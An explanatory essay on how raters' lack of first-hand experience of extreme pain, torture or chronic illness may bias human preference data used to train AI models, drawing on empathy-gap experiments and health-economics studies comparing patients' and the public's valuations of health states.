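# Experience gaps in human feedback about extreme outcomes

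## How human ratings train AI, and what an experience gap is

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human ratings. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the company uses many of these choices to shape how the system answers other people. Most requests are ordinary, but some concern extreme outcomes, which are states far better or worse than ordinary life, such as torture, the most severe pain, or a condition that people judge worse than death. Few raters have experienced any of these, and people who haven't experienced a state often value it differently from people who have. This difference is an experience gap, a term that doesn't imply that either group is right.

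Suppose a user with a sore but bearable back asks a chatbot about surgery. One answer recommends the operation because nearly all patients get relief. The other recommends exercise and patience because one operation in 500 leaves the patient with agonising nerve pain for life. (The numbers are invented.) Both answers give the odds correctly. A rater who weighs outcomes by their probability will prefer the operation if they think the nerve pain is less than about 500 times as bad as the relief is good, and exercise if they think it is worse than that. Two raters who agree on every medical fact will therefore pick opposite answers if one would put the figure at 300 and the other at 1,000. Neither has had the pain, and the company receives only their choices, not these figures.

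### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual way to train AI on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it in three stages. First, engineers take a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text and fine-tune it on selected requests paired with good responses. Second, raters compare outputs, and the engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model takes a request and a response and produces a single score, which is higher for responses that raters would tend to prefer. Third, the engineers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much.

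In that last stage, the reward model scores responses in place of the raters, on requests that no rater saw. What it learned about nerve pain from a few comparisons may therefore affect how it scores responses about palliative care or the treatment of prisoners. Averaging over many raters removes random errors, but an error that most raters share can remain in the data.

Ratings also record little about how strongly raters feel. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that raters commonly mark their preference on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Early projects that collected eight grades of preference still reduced each answer to A or B before training the reward model. This erases the difference between a rater who finds the risk of nerve pain slightly off-putting and one who finds it unthinkable. The reward model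 can then infer strength of feeling only from how often raters agree, so a mild preference that everybody holds can look stronger than a fierce one that half of them hold. This matters more than usual for extreme outcomes, because the dispute is about how bad they are.

Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets open to researchers typically contain the request, the responses and the rating, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. An outsider could not tell from this information whether the person who judged the responses about the back operation had ever been in severe pain.

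### Feedback from AI models and written principles

Human ratings are no longer the only source of guidance in training. Many teams that are new to RLHF skip human data and have an AI model compare responses instead, and Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest systems is not public. Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot, Claude, and said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In one suite of tests, OpenAI has a grader model check answers against the Spec using short rubrics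 that researchers drafted with AI help.

These documents change where an experience gap can enter, but they do not obviously close it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and that many more from research, policy, legal and other teams give input, as does the public. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and expects to consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. Some of these contributors have surely been through terrible things, but neither company describes choosing anyone for that reason, and most probably have not experienced the extreme states discussed here. An AI model that ranks answers has at least been trained on first-hand accounts of such states, along with far more writing by people who were guessing what they are like.

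One passage of the new Spec comes close to addressing the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its instruction that the model should weigh both what a user wants now and how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. This is a sensible guard against haste, but a user who spends a week thinking about the risk of nerve pain still has not felt that pain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

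### Decision utility and experienced utility

We can only say that a rater is wrong about the nerve pain if we have a standard to compare the rating with. The most common standard is experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while it lasts. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes this from decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which economists infer from what people choose. Experienced utility is the older meaning of "utility". Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who wrote in 1789 that pleasure and pain are our "sovereign masters", used the word that way, but economists gradually dropped that meaning.

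Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference between decision utility and experienced utility with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility. Economists' two standard reasons for ignoring this difference were that nobody can observe a feeling and that rational people will choose whatever feels best anyway. Kahneman and colleagues respond to the first by pointing out that reports of pleasure and pain follow orderly patterns that are similar from person to person, much as reports of loudness do. They respond to the second with the toaster example, in which the man has no preference for the toaster that doesn't shock him. They add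 that experienced utility is the right yardstick only where a separate value judgement makes it so, and they do not think it covers everything people care about.

A rater's mark is a weak kind of decision utility, because the rater chooses between two texts about what somebody else should do and bears none of the result. The choice rests on what Kahneman and colleagues call predicted utility, a belief about how an outcome would feel. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that raters' responses often express no real preference and that the field should find out what it is measuring before it refines how to combine them. If that is true of ordinary questions with a moral side, it is very likely true of questions about agonising nerve pain, on which a rater may never have had a view before being asked.

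*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017), a health economics review, warns against equating "experienced utility" with "what patients say". When researchers ask patients how many years of life they would give up to be rid of their condition, the patients are still making a hypothetical trade, so their answers measure decision utility. A patient who has been ill for decades also has to imagine full health, which may be as hard as it is for a healthy person to imagine the illness.

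### Three ways of lacking an experience

People use "the rater lacks experience" to describe several different situations without distinguishing them. In the simplest, the rater has never been in the state in question. Someone whose worst pain has been a toothache has to imagine nerve pain from that and other people's descriptions.

Another rater had a kidney stone four years ago and is comfortable today. This rater may still misjudge severe pain because of the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people in one bodily or emotional state tend to misjudge the force of another, even one they have been in before. Recruiting raters with a history of severe pain would help with the toothache case but might do little here.

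A third rater has been in the state but remembers it inaccurately. Kahneman and colleagues review unusually direct evidence of this from colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital, who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. The later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final moments, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, which varied a great deal around a mean of 23 minutes. A second study left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of 682 patients. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but it improved patients' later ratings of the procedure because it made the ending less painful for many of them. Professional exposure did not help, since physicians' ratings of their patients' discomfort also neglected duration. These patients had minutes of discomfort in a clinic, and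 a memory of months in agony may work differently. Still, a rater who neglects duration would be a poor judge of the back operation, where the bad outcome is bad largely because it lasts for life.

All three differ from not knowing the facts. If a rater recommends the operation because they wrongly believe the risk is one in 50,000, the mistake has nothing to do with imagination, and the right number fixes it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example from AI research. A rater prefers that an AI agent take a short path that is safe only for a highly capable agent, because the rater mistakenly believes the trained agent will be that capable. Training on this preference can end in catastrophe, and a human study in the paper confirmed that beliefs about an agent's abilities shift people's preferences. In practice, a lack of facts can be hard to tell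 apart from a lack of experience. Health surveys describe a condition in a few short phrases, and Brazier and colleagues point out that the public and patients may read the same words and picture different conditions. Some of what looks like an experience gap could therefore be the result of a bad description.

An experience gap is also different from a demographic difference. Age, sex and nationality are recorded once and treated as fixed, and they are poor guides to whether a person has been in agony. The best evidence on this from AI data is *Activating the Annotator* (2026), which treats lived experience as something that can be active or dormant while a person is judging. Choosing raters for relevant experience made the material resonate more with them but did not raise their ratings of harm. When the task itself brought the experience to mind as they judged, both resonance and harm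 ratings rose. The study measured how harmful people judge a text to be, not how bad they think a state is, but it does suggest that asking about experience only at recruitment is a crude method, even if the question is about severe pain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that a rater's condition on the day also matters, because strain from distressing work could push many raters' preferences the same way, but they have no direct evidence yet from real preference data.

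### Errors in opposite directions

Evidence from outside AI suggests that people without experience of a bad state sometimes rate it as less bad than people with experience do, and sometimes as worse. A developer therefore cannot correct for inexperience simply by giving every extreme outcome more weight. In psychology experiments, people who are free of pain seem to underrate acute pain. In health economics, the usual finding is the opposite. Brazier and colleagues report that people with first-hand experience of impaired health tend to rate it higher than the general public does, and that the difference is larger when they rate the state they are in. Mental illness may be an exception, since some evidence suggests that people who have had it rate it as worse.

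The two findings can both be true, because they plausibly come from different mistakes. People who feel fine have trouble imagining pain at full strength, so they imagine a brief, intense state as milder than it is. When asked about a lasting condition such as blindness, people picture going blind rather than being blind, and they underestimate adaptation, the process by which life in a lasting condition becomes better than it was at the onset. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) adds a "focusing illusion", in which people overestimate how much whatever they are attending to will matter in their actual lives.

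The back operation falls between the two because its bad outcome is both agonising and permanent. A rater might put the nerve pain at 300 times the relief because they can't imagine pain that intense, or at 1,000 times because they can't imagine anyone getting used to it. Nobody can tell from the number which error, if either, the rater made. Studies of patients don't settle the question for lasting pain either. Brazier and colleagues cite one comparison, across eight medical conditions, in which pain lowered patients' ratings of their own health by less than it lowered the public's ratings of imagined states. They cite another in which pain was the most important dimension for people rating their own health. Doubling the weight on pain might correct the ratings of a short, violent agony but make the ratings of a long disability worse. For a state that is both, it is not yet clear which way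 the ratings should be corrected.

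## Why people who are not in pain underrate it

The evidence that comfortable people underrate pain comes from psychology experiments, none of which used AI ratings. Most of them involve ice water, tiredness or childbirth. George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the theory that connects them. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) asked why people so often knowingly act against their own interests, and attributed this to "visceral factors": hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, craving for drugs, and physical pain.

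### Visceral states and the hot-cold empathy gap

A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad), and it also changes how much a person wants other things. Pain, for example, makes a painkiller more attractive. Loewenstein argues that such a state has too much influence on people while they are in it. Their attention narrows to themselves, the present and whatever would bring relief, and if the feeling is strong enough they will give up almost anything to end it. People who are not in the state give it too little weight, whether the pain is in their own future, their own past or someone else's body. This neglect is called the hot-cold empathy gap. Raters are a clear case of it, since they are usually comfortable and judging what happens to another person.

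Loewenstein traces the gap mainly to memory. People can replay a tune in their heads or picture a house they left years ago, but hardly anyone can call up a pain in the same way. In a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley, 59% of people who thought back to a painful event could remember something of the sensation, 41% could remember none of it, and nobody felt the pain again. However, some amputees report phantom pain that closely resembles the pain they had before losing the limb. Thinking about painful events that are easy to picture, such as a broken bone or a visit to the dentist, also produces immediate dread, occasionally more than the event deserves.

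If this is right, people will underrate some pains much more than others, especially those with nothing to picture. Plausible examples are nerve pain after a back operation, where there may be no visible wound, and going without sleep.

### Projection bias as a formula

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned a more general version of the idea into mathematics. Their claim is that people usually see which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Suppose a person is now in state s′ and is trying to predict how good or bad some event c will be in a different state, s. Then

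predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is how good or bad the event is for someone in state s, and u(c, s′) is how good or bad it would be for the person in their current state, s′. The number a ranges from 0, where the person predicts perfectly, to 1, where they assume their tastes won't change.

An experiment with snacks gives a rough idea of how large *a* is. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Of the people who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry again, 78% picked something unhealthy. Of those who were full both times, 26% did. People who had just eaten but would be hungry on the day should have chosen like the first group, but only 56% of them picked an unhealthy snack. If we treat these percentages as utilities, which they are not, purely for illustration, then *a* is (78 −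 56) / (78 − 26), or about 0.42. For hungry people choosing for a day when they would be full, the same calculation gives 0.31.

In an example where a is 0.4, an hour without painkillers is worth −100 to someone in severe pain and 0 to someone who is comfortable. A comfortable person predicting that hour in severe pain will put it at 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0, or −60. They correctly expect it to be bad but underestimate the suffering by two-fifths. The formula also makes people in severe pain overestimate how bad the same hour would be after recovery, putting it at −40 when it will be 0.

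Loewenstein and colleagues say this simple version is too restrictive as a general definition, because it would make a person exactly as bad at imagining cocaine addiction as at imagining thirst. An estimate of *a* from snacks is therefore weak evidence about its value for agony. If *a* did stay the same, people would underestimate the most extreme pain by the most, missing 400 units out of 1,000 compared with 40 out of 100. The formula also allows for people overrating how bad a lasting illness is, because they fail to imagine being used to it.

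### Judging torture with an arm in ice water

The United Nations convention defines torture by the severity of the pain or suffering, so officials who apply such definitions have to judge how bad a pain is, and they are rarely in pain at the time. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments on whether this affects such judgments. Participants judged how painful an interrogation tactic (exposure to cold, sleep deprivation or solitary confinement) was and whether it counted as torture.

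Carnegie Mellon University's *Crossing the Line* (2011) describes four experiments in which people judged how painful a tactic was and whether it was torture. Some participants were comfortable, while others were feeling a mild form of the distress the tactic causes. The uncomfortable participants had an arm in ice water, stood outside in the Chicago cold, were at the end of a night class after a full day's work, or were left out of a game. In all four experiments, they rated the tactic as more painful and were more likely to call it torture than the comfortable participants were.

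The researchers also looked at people who had felt the pain a few minutes earlier and were now comfortable. Their judgements were no different from those of people who had never felt it. Loewenstein concluded that "people can only empathize with pain when they are directly experiencing it".

A difference between the two groups' estimates doesn't show which group is wrong. Comfortable people may underestimate the pain, people in pain may overestimate it, or both. The researchers used the fourth experiment to decide, and concluded that the comfortable people were underestimating. Establishing this requires comparing both groups' estimates with how much the treatment hurts the person who undergoes it. Researchers can find that out for any cold they are willing to inflict on a volunteer, but not for weeks in solitary confinement. Applying findings about a chilled arm to a freezing cell therefore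 requires some further support.

Projection bias can explain a small part of why people feeling cold judge torture more severely. Someone with an arm in ice water is still much closer to comfort than to torture, so the formula predicts that they will underestimate torture too, only slightly less. If mild pain is worth −10 and severe pain −100, a comfortable person predicts −60 for severe pain and a person in mild pain predicts −64. If a few minutes of cold shifts people's judgement by much more than that, something besides projection must be contributing, and attention is the obvious candidate. Cold is hard to ignore while you are feeling it, and the focusing illusion would then lead you to give it too much weight. Loewenstein's theory also allows for people attributing their own state to others, like a parent who is hot from carrying a baby and assumes the baby is hot too.

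Research on tiredness also suggests that people who have felt only a mild form of a state fail to imagine most of what the extreme form is like. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007) reports an experiment in which 78 Amsterdam students read about a student who had studied less than planned and blamed fatigue. On a seven-point scale, fresh readers rated the influence of fatigue at 4.00, those who had just done ten minutes of exhausting memory exercises rated it at 4.82, and those who had done twenty minutes rated it at 5.54. In later experiments, Nordgren found that being in one visceral state changed people's judgement only of behaviour driven by that same state. An ice bath may therefore help someone understand cold without helping them understand nerve pain.

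The only evidence about torture itself is testimony. Loewenstein cites an analysis of reports by 220 American airmen interrogated by their captors in the Korean War. It found that prisoners who failed to recognise what was compelling them felt the effects more strongly, especially the guilt. Irena Scherbakowa, who had interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror, told Loewenstein of people who had betrayed friends or confessed to invented crimes after interrogators kept them awake or made them stand for hours. The memory still haunted them years later, perhaps because they could no longer understand why such "mild" methods had broken them. This evidence is much weaker than an experiment, but it comes from people who had experienced such coercion, and it fits the idea that even they lose their grasp of how powerful it is.

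A narrow definition of torture can come from self-serving bias as well as from a failure to imagine the pain. *Torture in the Eyes of the Beholder*, a companion article on the law by McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein, describes how officials favour narrower definitions when they think their own country is under threat. A rater who approves of harsh treatment for a terrorist suspect could be underrating the pain, or could know how bad it is and think the treatment justified.

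### What people will accept for five dollars

*Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) tested the gap with choices that had real consequences. The 82 participants, students and staff at the University of Illinois, considered 15 offers: $1, $3 or $5 for keeping a hand in ice water for one, three, five, seven or nine minutes. The researchers told them that one offer would be drawn at random a week later, and that anyone who had accepted it would have to go through with it or lose the money. Most participants had already held a hand in water at about 2°C for 30 seconds. A control group had only seen the bucket and heard what the others did.

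The controls accepted 9.9 of the 15 offers on average, while the people who had felt the water accepted 4.2. Yet both groups gave almost identical ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was, or would be. This is a problem for anyone who collects ratings, because a rater may call nerve pain "extremely intense", as a patient would, and still give it too little weight against the benefit of an operation.

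The experiment also casts doubt on Loewenstein's later remark that only people in pain can empathise with it. Some participants made their choices a week after the ice water, when they were comfortable, and still accepted far fewer offers than the controls. How much participants forgot depended on what they had attended to. People told to concentrate on the cold accepted 4.7 offers straight afterwards, and a similar group accepted 3.9 after a week, a difference well within chance. Others believed the experiment was about manual dexterity and concentrated on screwing a nut onto a bolt under the water. Those who chose immediately accepted 2.6 offers, while those who waited a week accepted 5.6. Read and Loewenstein suggest that distracted people store mostly the distress, which they can't feel again later, while people who attend to the sensation store something they can describe and use.

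A week-old memory helped here, while a memory only minutes old made no difference to judgements of torture. The most likely reason is that the people with a hand in the bucket were deciding about the same pain again, for themselves, while the people judging interrogation had to extrapolate from their own mild pain to someone else's terrible pain. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is correct, experience mainly helps people judge states close to ones they have been in, so having had a kidney stone might help a rater with questions about kidney stones but not with much else.

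### Before, during and after labour

Childbirth is one of the few severe pains that researchers can study as it happens, in people who knew it was coming. For *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia for the birth. According to Loewenstein, a majority said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, and most of these changed their minds once labour began to hurt. After the birth, they shifted back towards wanting to avoid it. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decisions.

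Christensen-Szalanski explained women's reversals about anaesthesia during labour as a result of discounting the future, which gives extra weight to whatever is about to happen. Loewenstein objects that, if so, at least some women should have changed their minds as the date approached, but none did until they were in labour and felt the pain. That favours the empathy gap as an explanation, although the decision to avoid anaesthesia was not binding, so women may have felt free to state what they hoped for.

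The evidence is mixed on whether the experienced mothers had forgotten the pain. Loewenstein counted roughly as many studies in which women remembered labour pain accurately or slightly exaggerated it as studies in which they remembered it as milder than it was. Read and Loewenstein point to what may be the best-controlled study, in which women remembered the pain as worse than it had been. They also cite a study in which women who had and had not given birth put the pain of labour at the same level, which suggests that such reports may reflect common belief as much as memory. A woman can therefore know that her last labour was agonising and still misjudge what she will want during the next one.

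It is unclear which of her preferences should count. There is strong reason to listen to her during labour, when she has the pain fully in view. But according to the theory that explains the empathy gap, intense pain crowds out everything else, which would include her reasons for wanting to avoid anaesthesia. Even mild pain alters unrelated choices. In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017), researchers applied painful heat to people's forearms while they made decisions about money. When in pain, the 107 participants took more risks with possible gains, though not with equivalent losses, and were more inclined to choose a small payment now over a larger one later. The researchers suggest that people in pain want something to offset it, and that money can serve this purpose.

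A woman's judgement after the birth doesn't settle the matter either. Kannan, Jamison and Datta, anaesthesia researchers at Harvard, note that many women who choose natural childbirth end up asking for an epidural, and that being unprepared for one can leave them disappointed with the birth. Some of that disappointment may come from bad preparation, and some may arise because a woman who is comfortable again has difficulty remembering why she asked. People are comfortable for far more of their lives than they are in labour, so a method that gave equal weight to her judgement at every moment would nearly always favour the view she holds when she is not in pain.

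### Whether hardship makes better judges

Recruiting people who have been through pain may not solve this problem, because people can underrate their own pain minutes after it stops. In a study by Nordgren, forty students took a hard memory test with one arm in ice water, dried off, and spent ten minutes on something else. They were then told, falsely, that they had done badly. Before explaining their score, half put the arm back in ice water and half put it in water at room temperature. The first group rated the cold 5.40 out of 7 as a cause of the bad result, and the second rated it 4.42. The second group was also readier to blame their own character and less satisfied with how they had done.

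Telling people to correct for how they felt did not help. In an experiment with 148 students, Nordgren asked some rested readers to judge the tired student as if they were tired themselves, and some tired readers to set their tiredness aside, but the usual difference between rested and tired readers remained.

These findings warrant some caution. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the ice-water experiment about three times in a hundred, which is fairly weak evidence from a study of 40 people. Loewenstein or Nordgren is also an author of most of the pain experiments described so far, so large independent replications would be valuable. And Nordgren concedes that nobody knows how much the cold was really to blame, so the students with an arm in the bucket may have overestimated its effect.

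Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren found in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015) that people who had come through a distressing event judged someone who failed to cope with a similar one more harshly than did people who had never faced it or were still going through it. In one study, according to Quartz's *The science of empathy*, 323 people read about a bullied teenager who either coped well or lashed out violently. Participants who had been bullied had more compassion than others for the teenager who coped, but less than others for the teenager who became violent.

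The researchers' explanation combines two thoughts, "I can't quite remember how hard it was" and "I got through it". Someone who believes both will conclude that other people ought to manage too. The Real Good Center, at the University of Florida, applies this to rehabilitation programmes that former addicts help design and to welfare programmes that rely on people who used to be poor. Such people may be less patient with those still struggling than anyone expects. A former pain patient who rates an AI's advice to someone begging for stronger medication could react the same way.

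By contrast, Jarrett (2016), in *People who have experienced more adversity show more compassion*, reports a study in which people who had suffered more adversity tended to feel more compassion. The study concerns hardship in general, so it is compatible with the earlier finding about how people judge someone who fails at the very thing they survived. But people who feel more compassion don't necessarily have a more accurate idea of the pain. *Guilt underlies compassion among those who have suffered adversity* (2023) proposes that survivors feel guilty when they see others suffer, and that this guilt accounts for part of their extra compassion. A rater moved by guilt might give severe pain more weight than a comfortable stranger would, and might even judge it more accurately, without remembering what the pain was like.

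## Why healthy people rate illness worse than patients do

Comfortable people seem to underrate short pains, but healthy people usually rate life with a lasting illness as worse than patients do. The evidence for this comes from health economics, not AI data. Health services must compare treatments as different as hip replacements and antidepressants, so they need a number for how good or bad life is in each state of health. Researchers have asked both patients and healthy people for these numbers, and dozens of studies compare the answers.

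### Turning years of life into a value

The most common way to get such a number is the time trade-off (TTO). An interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the person would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the person finds the two options equally good. If this happens at seven years, the person would give up three of the ten years to avoid the state, so its value is 7/10, or 0.7. Full health has a value of 1, being dead has a value of 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead have negative values.

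Researchers can't run this interview for every possible state. The EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each, which makes 3,125 possible states. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults chosen to represent the British public. Each adult valued ten states, and together they covered 102. Researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers to estimate a value for every state, with the worst at −0.567. The resulting table is called a value set.

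Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) fitted such a model in a smaller Dutch study, *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, using ratings that 212 members of the public made on a visual scale. The model starts at 0.87 and subtracts 0.13 for some trouble walking and 0.08 for some pain, so a person with both problems gets 0.66.

These numbers affect which treatments patients can have. NICE, which advises the English health service on new medicines, calculates a treatment's benefit by multiplying the value of a health state by the time a patient spends in it. According to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new British value set.

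A value set has the same weakness as a reward model. If most of the sample misunderstands illness in the same way, the mistake will also affect the values of states that nobody in the sample considered.

### Who answers, and whose health they value

Sets of health values can differ in whether the respondents are patients or members of the public, and in whether they value their own health or a state described to them. The British value set uses the public's values for described states, while a Swedish one uses the values that about 45,000 members of the public gave their own health. Brazier and colleagues point out that most research compares patients' values for their own health with the public's values for described states. This comparison varies both the respondents and what they value, so a difference need not come from experience of the illness.

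In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) reports a meta-analysis with A.M. Stiggelbout that tries to separate the two. They pooled 30 studies, which gave 40 comparisons between patients and other people. Patients' values were 0.20 standard deviations higher on average, which Peeters calls a small to moderate difference. The gap was 0.67 standard deviations when patients valued their own health and 0.14 when both groups valued a description.

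The TTO results show the same contrast in a form that is easier to interpret. Patients valuing their own health gave answers 0.24 higher than other people did, or almost two and a half years in ten. When both groups valued descriptions, the difference was 0.02, or about two and a half months. However, the larger figure comes from only three comparisons, and Peeters warns that the contrast between own and described health is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

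The gap also depends on the method. Across all comparisons, it was 0.05 with the TTO and 0.04 with a visual scale. The standard gamble, which asks what risk of death someone would accept for a chance of full health, showed no significant gap. Peeters attributes this to most people disliking the risk of death so much that their answers bunch near the top of the scale, whatever they think of the illness. This is relevant to AI raters, who often judge advice about risks, because two raters who both reject a dangerous operation may have very different ideas of the condition it would treat.

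Krabbe and colleagues think the method of measurement explains most of the gap. They had 48 cancer patients, 27 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the public judge the same 17 descriptions of health states by ranking them, placing them on a visual scale and completing a time trade-off (TTO). All three groups ranked the states in nearly the same order and, with some exceptions, put them at similar points on the scale. Only the TTO produced a large difference, with patients giving higher values to almost every state. Similarly, people in Read and Loewenstein's ice-water experiment who agreed about how bad the pain was made different trades to avoid it. But the Dutch patients were about 20 years older than the public sample, and the researchers did not adjust for this. A person of 64 may feel differently from a person of 44 about giving up years of life, even if they view the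 illness in the same way.

### Cases that break the pattern

In Singapore, patients gave lower values than the public did. For *Comparison of health state values derived from patients and individuals*, Gandhi, Tan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 157 people with heart disease, 169 with cancer and 169 members of the public about ten described states. Heart patients' values were 0.11 lower than the public's on average. Most of this difference seems to reflect the patients' social and demographic characteristics, since it was no longer significant after adjusting for them. After the adjustment, heart patients valued mild states 0.08 higher than the public did. This would fit the "contrast effect" described in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, in which people who have been seriously ill make light of minor problems.

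In *What Difference Does It Make?*, Goodwin, Green and Hawton compared time trade-off (TTO) values for multiple sclerosis from 1,635 people with the disease and 1,702 members of the public. As with most illnesses, the patients gave higher values overall, especially to severe states, but they gave lower values to states in which thinking and memory were badly impaired. Raising all the public's values by a single correction would therefore move those for cognitive problems further from the patients' values.

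Mental illness is harder to classify, and Peeters left it out of the meta-analysis. Brazier and colleagues cite evidence that people who have had mental health problems give them more weight, relative to physical ones, than the public does. When large samples in Sweden and China valued their own health, anxiety or depression lowered the values they gave more than any other problem on the questionnaire. But Goodwin and colleagues found that people with multiple sclerosis gave depression less weight than the public did.

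A small pilot study suggests that the public may misjudge how depression affects a person's life. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, asked 62 people how six health states would affect things like enjoyment and relationships, then compared their answers with survey reports from 8,022 people, most of whom had an illness. The public expected someone with extreme pain, severe trouble walking and moderate anxiety or depression to enjoy life less than someone with severe anxiety or depression and milder physical problems. A model based on the survey predicted the reverse. But the public and the model both ranked the state with extreme anxiety or depression last, below an otherwise identical state with extreme pain instead. Only 115 people in the survey reported extreme pain, so the model's predictions about it are uncertain.

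Mental illness is an exception, plausibly because it leaves less room for adaptation. A person who loses the use of their legs can learn other ways of getting around, and their mood can recover. Depression is itself a low mood, so a person can hardly get used to it and feel fine. Constant severe pain may be more like depression than paralysis in this respect. If so, the usual finding that healthy people rate illness worse than patients do would be a poor guide to it.

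The gap usually almost disappears when both groups value descriptions, but the most recent comparison still found one. Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) gave ten descriptions to 72 survivors of thyroid cancer and 70 members of the public in *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*. The survivors gave higher values to all ten. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the average difference was 0.044, or about five months in ten years. Many of the survivors had had more advanced cancer and more extensive surgery than the descriptions covered, so these states may have seemed mild by comparison.

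Carlisle and colleagues also cite a Quebec study that found the opposite. Patients with breast or colorectal cancer gave health states lower values than the public did, and the difference grew as the states got worse. Krabbe and colleagues' cancer patients also reacted more strongly to severe problems. On the visual scale, they took off an extra 0.28 if a state included any problem at the worst level, compared with 0.17 for the public. These patients had received their diagnosis only four to six weeks earlier, so they had little time to adapt. The findings therefore conflict for severe states, which matter most here. People with multiple sclerosis rated such states better than the public did, while two groups of cancer patients rated them worse.

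### Descriptions that leave too much out

The simplest explanation for the gap is that patients and the public picture different conditions when they read the same short description. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who explained an answer to a question about walking by saying, "I just kind of took it as wheeling." That patient would report fewer problems than someone reading the question literally would expect.

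Adding one fact to a description of an illness can change people's choices. *Sick but satisfied* added a level of satisfaction with life or health to such descriptions. People who read that satisfaction was high became more willing to choose a longer life in poor health. People who read that satisfaction with health was low became more likely to choose a shorter life in full health, except when the description already included extreme pain. The paper suggests that readers had assumed that anyone in extreme pain would be dissatisfied. Agony may therefore be easier to describe than disability, in that readers already assume it makes people dissatisfied. But the ice-water experiments suggest that readers may still underestimate how bad it is.

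The focusing illusion may also lead healthy people to ignore the parts of life an illness doesn't affect, such as friends, music or a favourite television programme. Brazier and colleagues report that patients pay attention to both good and bad aspects of their lives. However, two earlier studies of healthy people's judgements, from 2001 and 2003, gave reasons to doubt that the illusion explains much of the gap.

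### What dialysis patients feel, and what healthy people expect

A third possible explanation is that healthy people imagine starting dialysis or going blind, rather than the years that follow. This overlaps with a failure to foresee adaptation, and few studies can distinguish the two. But researchers can test whether healthy people's predictions about the later years are accurate.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, did this with 49 patients whose kidneys had failed. Each needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, for about three hours at a time, and had been on this treatment for at least three months. The researchers matched every patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments during the day,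 and they rated how they felt at each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). These ratings come close to measuring experienced utility, because nobody had to remember or predict their feelings.

The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83. The difference was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.23. The healthy people then read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how they would feel after living that way for at least a year. Their average estimate was −0.38, which means they expected to feel bad more than good, although the patients felt good more than bad.

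Riis and colleagues checked several ways this result could be misleading. The description was fair, since patients who read it predicted a mood of 0.63, very close to what they reported for a typical week. Healthy people remembered their own week as 0.23 worse than it had been, so their low estimates for dialysis patients may partly reflect a general tendency to underestimate mood. But they underestimated the patients' mood by 1.08, so this tendency can explain only about a fifth of the error.

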